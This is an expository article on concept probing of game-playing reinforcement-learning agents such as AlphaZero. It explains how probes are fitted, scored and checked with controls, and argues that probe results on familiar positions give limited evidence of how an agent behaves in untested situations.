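# Concept probing of game-playing reinforcement-learning agents as a test of robustness before deployment

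## Game-playing agents, learned concepts and robustness

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Programs trained this way play chess, Go and several other games better than any human. What they have learned is stored in the internal numbers of a neural network, which people cannot read directly. Concept probing reads part of it with a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts from those numbers whether a human-defined property, such as "the king is in check", is true of the current position. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) presents the method as a way to examine self-taught agents whose robustness people cannot otherwise foresee. It is harder to establish whether a list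 of learned concepts lets anyone predict what an agent will do in an untested situation, and most of the evidence on this comes from games.

### How an agent learns to play

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. In a board game, as Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), the position is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and the result is the *reward*, which commonly comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible move in a given state. The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy.

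A single chess position shows these parts at work. White is to move and has only two legal moves, king to b1 or king to b2, both of which lead to a draw. The position belongs to a family of puzzles that chess players composed to mislead computers. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave it to a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that they had trained on a reduced budget. The policy put roughly equal probability on the two moves, which is reasonable, since neither is better. The network's value estimate was wrongly a win for White after either move, but it came down to a draw after AlphaZero searched ahead.

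The search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it takes the move *a* in state *s* that has the highest sum

Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have tried the move, and C(s) is an exploration rate that grows slowly as the search goes on. The first term favours moves that have led to good results so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. For example, one visit to b1 doubles the divisor for that move, which makes the search more likely to choose b2 next. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network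 evaluates it, and the algorithm averages the result into Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, the agent normally plays the move with the most visits.

The network's estimates come from self-play, in which the agent plays both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random parameters and gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Each finished game yields an outcome *z*, and each position in it yields the distribution of moves **π** that the search arrived at. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss

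(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p**,

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the value estimate *v* towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy **p** towards the choices of the search. The policy thus comes to imitate the search, and the search, starting from a better policy, looks in better places.

The division of labour between network and search matters for probing because a concept probe examines only the network. Zahavy and colleagues report that when AlphaZero picks moves from its policy alone, its rating falls by about 1,000 points on the Elo scale used in competitive chess. A player rated that far below an opponent has an expected score of well under one per cent. In the two-move position, examining only the network would have revealed a confident error that the complete agent corrected.

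The network is a chain of *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 20 main blocks. Its input is an 8 × 8 grid stacked 119 deep, which encodes the current position and the seven before it. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, and two final parts, the policy head and the value head, turn the last block's output into move probabilities and a value. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*. They differ from one position to the next, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. People call such a network a black box because none of its activations is labelled.

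### Concepts, distribution shift and robustness

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any user-specified function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as a score for how freely one side's pieces can move. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, use a narrower definition in their study of Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. They define a concept as a useful pattern of cells that recurs across many board configurations, and say an agent understands it if the agent both recognises the pattern and exploits what follows from it. The broader sense is more useful here because it treats a concept as a property of a game position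 that people can define and label, which leaves open whether a given agent represents or uses it.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets. Researchers have used the term loosely, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to pin it down by asking which part of the interaction has changed. They start from the joint probability of everything in a single step: the state, what the agent observes of it, the action, the next state and the reward. A shift is a change in this joint distribution, and it can enter at five points:

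- the states from which the agent starts;
- the way states give rise to observations;
- the way the agent's chosen policy turns into executed actions;
- the way actions lead to new states;
- the way the environment assigns rewards.

In their own small grid-world experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of training methods depended on which component shifted. They conclude that anyone claiming robustness should state which changes were tested, since good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another.

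NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk-management framework, follows an international standard in defining a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST also uses the term "contextual robustness", which counts real-world contexts and users' expectations among those circumstances. For agents that face opponents, the definition must also account for an opponent's ability to search for circumstances in which the agent is weak. Here, *robustness* means the degree to which an agent keeps performing as intended under distribution shift or against such an opponent.

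A high average score is limited evidence of robustness. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and lost none. Zahavy and colleagues trained a version with less compute, which solved 11.76 per cent of one set of puzzles made to defeat computers and 3.64 per cent of another, with a million simulations for each position. These results should be compared with care, because the version was clearly weaker than the original and the puzzles are a small selection chosen to be difficult. But a follow-up experiment suggests that the agent failed largely because of the positions it had practised on. When the researchers let it begin self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, its scores rose to 76.47 and 96.23 per cent. When it practised on only a random part of the second set, it scored 88.24 per cent on the rest. However,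 it scored only 11.76 per cent when it practised on one of the set's Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, and was tested on another.

This is partly because rare failures have little effect on an average score. Suppose an agent mishandles a kind of position that comes up once in a thousand ordinary games. A 100-game match would have about a 90% chance of never including it, and if it did come up, it would barely change the score. An opponent who knows how to steer towards that position could win every time. Something similar has happened in Go, where programs far stronger than any human lose to simple strategies. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes these strategies as easy for people to understand and defend against, and points to a gap between average-case and worst-case performance.

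A second difficulty is that two agents can earn the same score on familiar positions by different means, one by a rule that holds generally and the other by a shortcut that happens to work there. Testing on more games of the same kind would not solve this. Lovering and colleagues look past task performance for this reason. They argue that one cannot tell from the score alone whether a system is "right for the right reasons", so the score gives little help in predicting how the system will generalise.

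An evaluator who must approve an agent for use can test only a small fraction of the situations it could meet, and the informative failures may come only after release, when they do harm. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* warns that deploying systems that generalise poorly beyond their training creates and increases risk, and adds that a robust system should limit harm to people even in unexpected settings. The problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, where engineers often train agents in simulation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a policy learned in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically when the deployed environment differs slightly. The evaluator therefore needs some basis for judging how an agent will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

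### The proposal, in a modest and an ambitious form

Hammersborg and Strümke, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, start from control problems such as autonomous driving. Reinforcement learning suits these problems because the agent gathers its own experience and nobody has to specify each decision in advance. But the agent relies on a deep neural network that, in their view, humans cannot interpret. They write that humans therefore cannot directly interpret such an agent's actions or "foresee their robustness in different scenarios".

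Their remedy is to examine what the agent has learned. In many fields, experts already know which features of a situation matter. If researchers can detect whether the agent represents those features internally, they can compare its knowledge with the experts'. Hammersborg and Strümke hold that this comparison is crucial for human oversight and for ensuring that autonomous agents are stable and safe. To demonstrate it, they trained agents on two small chess boards and probed them for four concepts, including being in check and having more pieces than the opponent. The probes detected most of these concepts, though not equally in both agents. The method needs only a layered network and a concept that can be written as a function, so they expect it to work on classical control problems too.

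This reasoning combines a modest claim, that probing shows which concepts a network represents, with a more ambitious one, that knowing those concepts lets people anticipate how the agent will behave, even in situations where nobody has tested it. The opening complaint about unforeseeable robustness suggests the ambitious claim, which is the one an evaluator would care about. Hammersborg and Strümke's experiments address only the modest claim, and they keep to it in their discussion. They distinguish detecting a concept from knowing how the network uses it, and illustrate the difference with material advantage, the concept of having more pieces. A human player treats material advantage as a sign of who is likely to win. Both of the agents they probed represent the concept, but Hammersborg and Strümke say they cannot guarantee that either agent connects it with winning.

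The other early studies limit their claims in the same way. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation between human concepts and the network's representation, "and not causation in any forms". Lovering and colleagues warn that a network may encode information without using it, so they also tested how the agent plays.

If a probe accurately reads material advantage from an agent's activations, then those activations contain information about material advantage. The probe's accuracy does not show how the agent uses that information, which it may weigh heavily, lightly, or only in certain openings. It also does not show whether the agent will give up a rook to force checkmate in a type of position it has never met. Predicting that requires separate evidence about how the agent uses the concept and about whether that use generalises to new positions.

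### Why researchers use games, and what games leave out

Games suit concept probing partly because their rules are exact. A short program can determine without error whether a king is in check, so labelling positions for a probe takes almost no effort. Chess experts have also developed a vocabulary of concepts over centuries, and much of it is already in code. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish and wrote 116 more themselves. An agent's strength can also be measured, by Elo rating or, on small boards, by comparison with perfect play. Hammersborg and Strümke searched the full game tree of their 4 × 5 board and found that best play leads to a draw, so they could check that their agent had come to draw consistently.

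Small-scale simulation takes little computing: the whole Hex analysis took Lovering and colleagues about 24 hours on graphics processors. Training a full-sized agent takes far more. AlphaZero's self-play used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and Hammersborg and Strümke shrank the board to avoid such demands. By the estimate they cite, settling the value of the opening position in standard chess would mean evaluating some 10¹²³ positions, so an agent has to generalise from the small fraction it meets. AlphaZero has a further advantage for this research, which McGrath and colleagues stress: it never saw a human game, so any human concept in its network cannot have come from imitating people or from human labels.

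Board games, however, expose an agent to only some of the shifts it could meet in deployment. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, classifies these shifts: faulty sensors, actions that other forces alter or replace, changed dynamics, changed rewards and costs, and delays in observing or acting. A chess program ordinarily faces none of the physical ones, because it receives the full board position correctly, its moves are carried out as chosen, and the rules do not change. Only the starting position and the opponent vary. Evidence from board games therefore bears mainly on those two kinds of shift, and Wibowo and colleagues' argument implies that it cannot simply be carried over to the others. The gap extends beyond games, since none of the selected studies they mapped tested a shift in observation or in the execution of actions.

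Labelled examples of a concept are also harder to get outside a game. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that a probe needs many of them, ideally labelled using a definition that a program can apply, and that a simulator standing in for a real environment must produce examples like those the agent will encounter. A program can easily check whether the opponent's queen can be captured, but for "the pedestrian is about to step into the road", somebody would have to decide what counts and then build a simulation whose pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

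## How a concept probe is built and scored

In chess, a short program can supply the labels. The remaining steps in building a probe are collecting positions, recording what the network computes for each one, and fitting a small statistical model. McGrath and colleagues developed the procedure for AlphaZero from earlier work on image recognition, and Hammersborg and Strümke applied it to their small boards. Choosing the positions and interpreting the score are harder than fitting the model, which is routine.

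### From labelled positions to a fitted probe

Building a concept probe starts with a labelling function, which returns 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no concept such as "in check" and a score for a graded concept.

The researcher then needs positions, half of them with the concept and half without. In most chess positions nobody is in check, so a probe for check that always answered "no" would look accurate on an unbalanced set. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive, removed duplicates, and trained each yes-or-no probe on between 50,363 and 100,000 of them. No such archive exists for 4 × 5 chess, so Hammersborg and Strümke played saved versions of their agents against each other, with some noise in the choice of moves for variety, and sampled until they had 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without it.

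Lovering and colleagues built their Hex boards instead. They placed a pattern on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. For the boards without the concept, they used the same number of pieces but scattered those that had formed the pattern, so a probe could not succeed merely by counting pieces.

Next, the researcher keeps the agent fixed, runs every position through its network and stores the activations of each layer. Repeating this for *checkpoints*, the versions of the network saved during training, gives one probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. McGrath and colleagues plotted the scores on a grid of layers against training time to see where and when a concept becomes readable in the network. They fitted all the probes for a concept in the same way and on the same positions, so a difference in score between two layers must come from the network.

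The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as "yes". If **z**ₙ stands for the activations in position *n* and cₙ for its label, fitting the probe means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

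(1/N) Σₙ (σ(**w** · **z**ₙ + b) − cₙ)² + λ‖**w**‖₁ + λ|b|.

The first part is the average squared error over the N training positions. The rest is an L1 penalty, which is a chosen number λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the constant.

In an invented example, a probe has only two non-zero weights, 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5. If the two activations in a position are 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, which counts as a "yes". If the label is 1, the squared error is about 0.03. With λ = 0.01, the value Hammersborg and Strümke used, the penalty is 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.035, about as large as the error on this position. A third weight would therefore have to reduce the average error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. Without it, a probe could fit chance patterns in the training set,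 because a single AlphaZero block supplies 16,384 activations and the set may hold only 50,000 positions.

The last step is to score the probe on positions that played no part in fitting it. Hammersborg and Strümke held back a fifth of theirs. On a balanced set, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, so both groups rescale:

corrected score = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For graded concepts, McGrath and colleagues drop the function σ and report r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe also has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average has an r² of 0.

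A second measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on a control task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe for a Hex pattern is right on 90 per cent of held-out boards, and that a second probe is right on 62 per cent of boards with scrambled cells. The corrected score is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80, and the selectivity is 90 − 62 = 28 percentage points. The two measures give very different figures for the same probe, so comparing scores across studies requires checking which measure each study used.

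### What the controls rule out

Even a corrected score of 0.80 may have little to do with what the agent has learned. Researchers use several controls to narrow down the possible explanations.

The simplest check is to replace the labels with random ones. Hammersborg and Strümke did this and found scores of about zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues similarly trained probes to predict random numbers. A score near zero suggests that the procedure does not produce falsely high scores, for example because test labels leaked into training. But this is a weak check on the probe itself, because random labels are unrelated to the positions, so even an extremely flexible probe would score about zero on held-out positions.

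Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder control for probes that read grammatical categories from a language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task, including on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's category. Its accuracy therefore shows how much the probe can learn without relying on grammatical structure in the activations.

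Hex positions do not recur the way words do, and Lovering and colleagues kept the original labels but scrambled the boards, moving each cell's contents to another cell with the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards contain the same information as the originals, but the pieces no longer form anything meaningful in Hex. If a probe does almost as well on the activations for these boards, it is probably working out the pattern from piece locations that the network merely passes along. But the scrambled boards are also unlike anything the network trained on, so part of the gap in accuracy between original and scrambled boards could come from the network handling strange input badly in general.

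A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut that a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an intermediate state in a language model's chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control. A comparable control in chess would shuffle the "in check" labels among positions with equal numbers of pieces, to test whether the probe is only detecting the stage of the game.

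Comparing a probe's scores on the trained network and an untrained one helps to establish whether the agent acquired the concept through training. In Hammersborg and Strümke's 6 × 6 chess agent, probes could detect material advantage and the threat of checkmate before any training, so a high score after training would by itself have overstated training's effect. They attribute the untrained network's result to its size and its skip connections, which carry a layer's output forward unchanged.

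A concept may also be easy to read from the raw input, before the network has done anything. McGrath and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues check for this by probing the input as well. For example, a linear probe can recover each player's piece count directly from AlphaZero's input. A theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that no layer contains more information about a position than the input does, so a layer can only make some of that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which holds as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. When a simple probe does better on the tenth layer than on the input, the network has done part of the computation that the concept requires.

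Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a general scale. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input. The probe's result then becomes a share of the distance between them:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In a board game, the ceiling for most concepts is 1 because the position determines the label. The floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher thinks to include. Garg applied such floors to four well-known probing studies of language models, including one on the board game Othello. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

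None of these controls sets a threshold above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues say there is no clear line between r² = 0 and r² = 1. They give more weight to comparisons, and consider a sharp jump in score during training better evidence than a high score alone. "Decodable" is therefore relative, so a claim that an agent has a decodable concept should name the controls that the probe beat.

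### Simple and complex probes

A logistic probe can only add up weighted activations, while a small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways. Researchers disagree about which makes the better probe.

McGrath and colleagues prefer simple probes because a powerful one may learn relationships of its own instead of detecting what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang's results show how large this effect can be. On the real grammatical task, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent and the other 92.8. Their selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more complex probe could have produced most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity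 to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy, so a probe's size matters as well as its type.

The choice between accuracy and selectivity can reverse a conclusion. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy without showing much about grammar.

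*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which favours more complex probes, objects that the control task is unlike natural language because its ideal solution is pure memorisation. The objection has some force, because a probe that is good at memorising may still get its score on the real task by reading grammar. Low selectivity leaves the source of the score uncertain, but it does not prove that the concept is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects the effort needed to extract a concept as well as the final accuracy.

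Simple probes have the opposite weakness and can miss information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one per square, each of which becomes positive when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. The L1 penalty may leave nonzero weights only on the activations for squares where this happens often. The probe would then miss possible captures on other squares, even though the network represents them.

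Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested this weakness in a setting where they could tell independently whether the information was present. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on chess positions written as 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The network compressed each position into a middle layer of 32 numbers, then reconstructed it from them with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Because the reconstruction is computed only from those 32 numbers, any concept a probe can read from it must also be present in the middle layer.

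They probed repeatedly during training for two simple concepts: whether White has a queen and whether that queen is on its starting square. In the reconstruction, probe accuracy rose or stayed at 100 per cent. In the middle layer, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell for both concepts. That probe alone would have suggested that the network was losing information about the queen. A neural-network probe with two small hidden layers gave a much more accurate picture.

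Pálsson and Björnsson call the experiment somewhat contrived, and the compression is severe. AlphaZero's layers are far wider, so its concepts may be less likely to share activations. The result matters more for compact networks such as the one in recent versions of the chess program Stockfish, which the same paper also probes. In that network, the neural probe's accuracy also followed a concept's importance for playing strength slightly more closely than the linear probe's did.

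The autoencoder result also weakens the idea that information must be linearly readable to count as represented. The non-linear layers after the bottleneck recovered the queen easily, and the later layers of a game-playing agent could likewise use information that a linear probe misses. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks a concept. A complex probe can score high by computing the concept itself, so its score is poor evidence that the agent has computed it. Reporting both scores, each with a control, guards against both mistakes.

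### When the probe meets unfamiliar positions

A probe is also a trained model, so it can fail under distribution shift just as the agent can. Testing on held-out positions does not reveal this, because they come from the same collection as the training positions. McGrath and colleagues note that if a probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept, it will still predict the concept correctly on the held-out positions.

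Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trace part of the problem to network width. A wide layer computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target, even if the layer's parameters are random. In a simulation, they generated points from two hidden coordinates and passed them through small networks of different widths. By a width of about 100, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network, matching its accuracy on a trained one. Other measures did distinguish the networks. When the researchers instead predicted the activations from the coordinates, they could account for about 20 per cent of the variation in the wide random network and 99 per cent in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. The random network also transferred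 worse to new conditions, except at large widths.

They then drew 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each of two visual styles, with the same layouts, and trained probes to read positions from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within one style but fell to 0.65 when they applied the probes to the other. A probe trained on that other style could still read the positions, so the drop came mainly from a change in how the model encoded them. Some of the encoding did carry over, since the correlation was only 0.23 with an untrained version of the model.

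A new combination of familiar concepts can cause a probe to fail, even if the network encodes each concept in the same way everywhere. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have activations, so concepts must share activations. In an invented chess example, two activations represent three concepts. A chance to capture the queen adds 1 to the first activation, and having more pieces adds 1 to the second. Being in check subtracts 2 from the first and adds 1 to the second.

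| Position | Activations | Can the queen be captured? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pieces only | (0, 1) | no |
| More pieces, queen capturable | (1, 1) | yes |
| More pieces, in check | (−2, 2) | no |
| Queen capturable, in check | (−1, 1) | yes |

If the probe's training data contain only the first three kinds of position, the rule "the first activation is above 0.5" is always right on those data, but it is wrong on the fourth kind. Retraining a linear probe on all four would not help, because (0, 1) lies exactly halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and a linear probe that classifies both of those as "yes" must also classify the point between them as "yes". Each position still has its own pair of numbers, so a non-linear method can tell them apart.

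Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, withholding certain combinations of concepts from training and testing on them. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right about 83 per cent of the time on the withheld combinations. A method that works out which few concepts are active in each input reached 92 per cent, and about 97 per cent when the researchers supplied the concepts' true directions. Their experiments on two real language models do not test for failure on withheld combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On familiar text, the linear probes did almost as well as the other method. It is also unclear how much sharing occurs inside a game-playing agent, where nobody has counted the concepts.

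There is also evidence of such failures outside board games. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes predicting whether a language model's answer is correct get worse when the task changes, although probes trained separately on each task still work well. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a model that controls a robot arm, in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*. They compared probes tested on familiar scenes, the same probes transferred to altered scenes, and probes retrained on the altered scenes. For the position of the object being handled, the transferred probes did worst in 92.9 per cent of comparisons, and the retrained probes recovered part of the loss. The study covers one model and one training run.

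Some probes keep working when conditions change, however. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a probe that its designers fitted once and then left unchanged on six language models. When the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, the probe still detected errors better than the models' own confidence did. With two changes at once, it kept this advantage on five of the six models. The changes were fairly mild, and the comparison is with the models' confidence rather than with the probe's accuracy on familiar text.

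A probe's score can also drop because the best score possible from the data has fallen, rather than because the network represents the quantity less well. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then changed the kind of data they received. The best possible r² fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe's share of the distance between the floor and this ceiling rose from 78 to 82 per cent.

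In chess that explanation rarely applies, because the arrangement of the pieces determines whether a king is in check, however unusual the position. If a check probe fails on unusual positions, either the network no longer represents check in a readable form, or it represents check in a form that the old probe cannot read. Training a new probe on the unusual positions would help distinguish these cases. That requires a supply of such positions, and an evaluator who has them can also watch how the agent plays them.

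## The argument from a learned concept to behaviour in a new situation

Suppose a probe can read "the opponent's queen can be captured" from a chess agent's activations. An evaluator concludes that the agent will win the queen when the chance arises in a kind of position that nobody has tested. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The concept is decodable: the probe reads it better than suitable controls can.
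2. The agent uses the concept in choosing its moves.
3. In the new position, the internal representation still tracks whether the queen can be captured.
4. The rest of the policy, together with any search, turns that information into the right move.
5. The agent lacks no other concept that the position requires.

A probe's score on familiar positions directly tests only the premise that the concept can be decoded from the agent's activations, and a suitable control can refute that premise. The other four premises need separate evidence.

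### How each premise can fail

Researchers have sometimes treated the fact that a probe can decode a concept from a network as a sign that the network uses the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, records the view that a linear probe reveals features the network relies on, but cautions that the method supports some interpretations of this kind better than others. If someone changed an agent's representation of a concept and the agent still chose the same moves, that would refute the claim that the agent uses the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads. For example, a chess network might compute which squares are under attack, and a probe could then decode whether the queen is on one of them, even if that information doesn't affect any move. *Representation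 in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a layer contains from information that later layers could use, and argues that a carefully chosen probe can establish both. Even then, the later layers may not use the information.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested directly whether language models playing simple games use the information that probes find in their activations. They used linear probes to read the opponent's hidden strategy or cards from the activations. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, as if the opponent had a different strategy or a stronger card, and checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the opponent really had that strategy or card. In repeated two-action games, the choices moved this way in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give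 50. For one model playing a form of poker, the figure was about 50. A weak result like this could mean that the model makes little use of the information, or that it uses the information in a form that the probe's direction does not capture.

The third premise fails if the representation stops tracking the concept when conditions change. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for a simple case, in which a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects and then has to classify blue ones. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the direction that separates red squares from red circles and the direction that separates the blue ones. The probe's error on blue objects is then roughly

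Φ(−α · d / 2σ),

where *d* is the distance between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue objects' scores on the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d/2σ is 2, the error is about 2 per cent when the directions coincide (α = 1), 16 per cent when α = 0.5, and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they are at right angles. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and a cut-off re-centred for the blue objects, so an unadjusted probe could do worse. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α levelled off well below 1.

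Like the old probe, the agent's later layers were fitted to familiar situations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that a shift can change how a language model's activations encode a concept. If the same happens in the agent, a newly trained probe could decode the concept accurately while the agent's later layers decode it incorrectly. Some representations do transfer to new situations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated street scenes to detect whether a pedestrian was present. The probes were correct on 82 to 98 per cent of 168 real photographs of similar scenes, depending on the model.

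An agent may also represent a concept correctly and then choose the wrong action. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to decode a model's beliefs about its opponent's strategy, then calculated the best reply to that strategy. This reply had a higher payoff than the model's own choices in about 95 per cent of games. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance between random and optimal play, but the best reply to its decoded beliefs would have covered 96.2 per cent of the distance that remained. These models were not trained to win such games, and the gap between representation and action may well be smaller in an agent that learned by self-play. Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked a model which of a truck's indicators was on. At five metres the probe was almost always right, while the model's answers were close to chance. They call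 this "cognitive failure", as opposed to "perceptual failure", where a linear probe cannot find the information either.

An agent can also fail because it lacks a concept that the new situation requires. Capturing the queen is a mistake if it allows checkmate on the next move, and an agent that does not recognise the danger will blunder even if it represents the queen perfectly. The driving models represented the presence of a nearby pedestrian well, but mostly did not represent the pedestrian's walking direction in a linearly readable form, and a driver needs to know both. Successful probes cannot establish that no concept is missing, because the evaluator would first have to know everything the new situation requires.

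A list of probed concepts may cover little of what a layer contains. In the image model that Kutluozen and colleagues studied, linear probes accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the positions of people and animals, but those positions accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in the activations. They warn that the structure a probe ignores may govern behaviour under distribution shift.

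These doubts add up quickly. If an evaluator is 90 per cent confident of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Without independence, the chance could range from 50 per cent, if no two premises ever fail together and each takes away a separate 10 points, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together. With independent premises, the evaluator would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each to be 90 per cent sure of the whole argument.

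The 59 per cent is confidence in the argument, and the agent could still find the right move in a way the argument does not cover, such as through a search that finds the capture after the network has missed it. The five figures would also differ in practice. Good controls can make decodability almost certain, while any number for "nothing else is missing" is largely a guess.

### When every key is red

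A toy example shows that a perfect probe score may be weak evidence about behaviour. In a small gridworld, each level contains a key and a ball. The agent earns a reward for reaching the key, and touching either object ends the level. During training every key is red and every ball is blue, so an agent can collect full reward by going to the key or by going to whatever is red.

An evaluator fits one probe for "the key is to the left of the agent" and another for "the red object is to the left of the agent", and the two labels agree on every training level. Fitting uses only activations and labels, so the two probes are identical and get the same score. Controls that use an untrained network or scrambled boards cannot separate the concepts either, because they also give both the same score. Deleting the probe's direction would disrupt both rules in the same way on these levels.

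The rules come apart only on certain new levels.

| Level | An agent that seeks the key | An agent that seeks red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red key, blue ball (training) | goes to the key | goes to the key |
| Red key, green ball | goes to the key | goes to the key |
| Blue key, blue ball | goes to the key | has no target |
| Blue key, red ball | goes to the key | goes to the ball |

Adding the green ball makes a level new but does not help tell the intended rule from a rival rule. A *distinguishing level* is one where the two rules require different behaviour, and the clearest example here is the level with the blue key and the red ball. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies the same idea to methods for finding concepts in language models. It trains them on data in which a feature of the surroundings nearly always accompanies the concept, then tests them on data in which that link is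 weaker, absent or reversed.

A few exceptions in training would not help the evaluator much. If one level in a hundred had a blue key and a red ball, a probe that detected only redness would still be right about the key in the other 99, and an agent that sought red would still earn the reward there. The evaluator would have to score the rare levels separately to notice that either one relied on colour.

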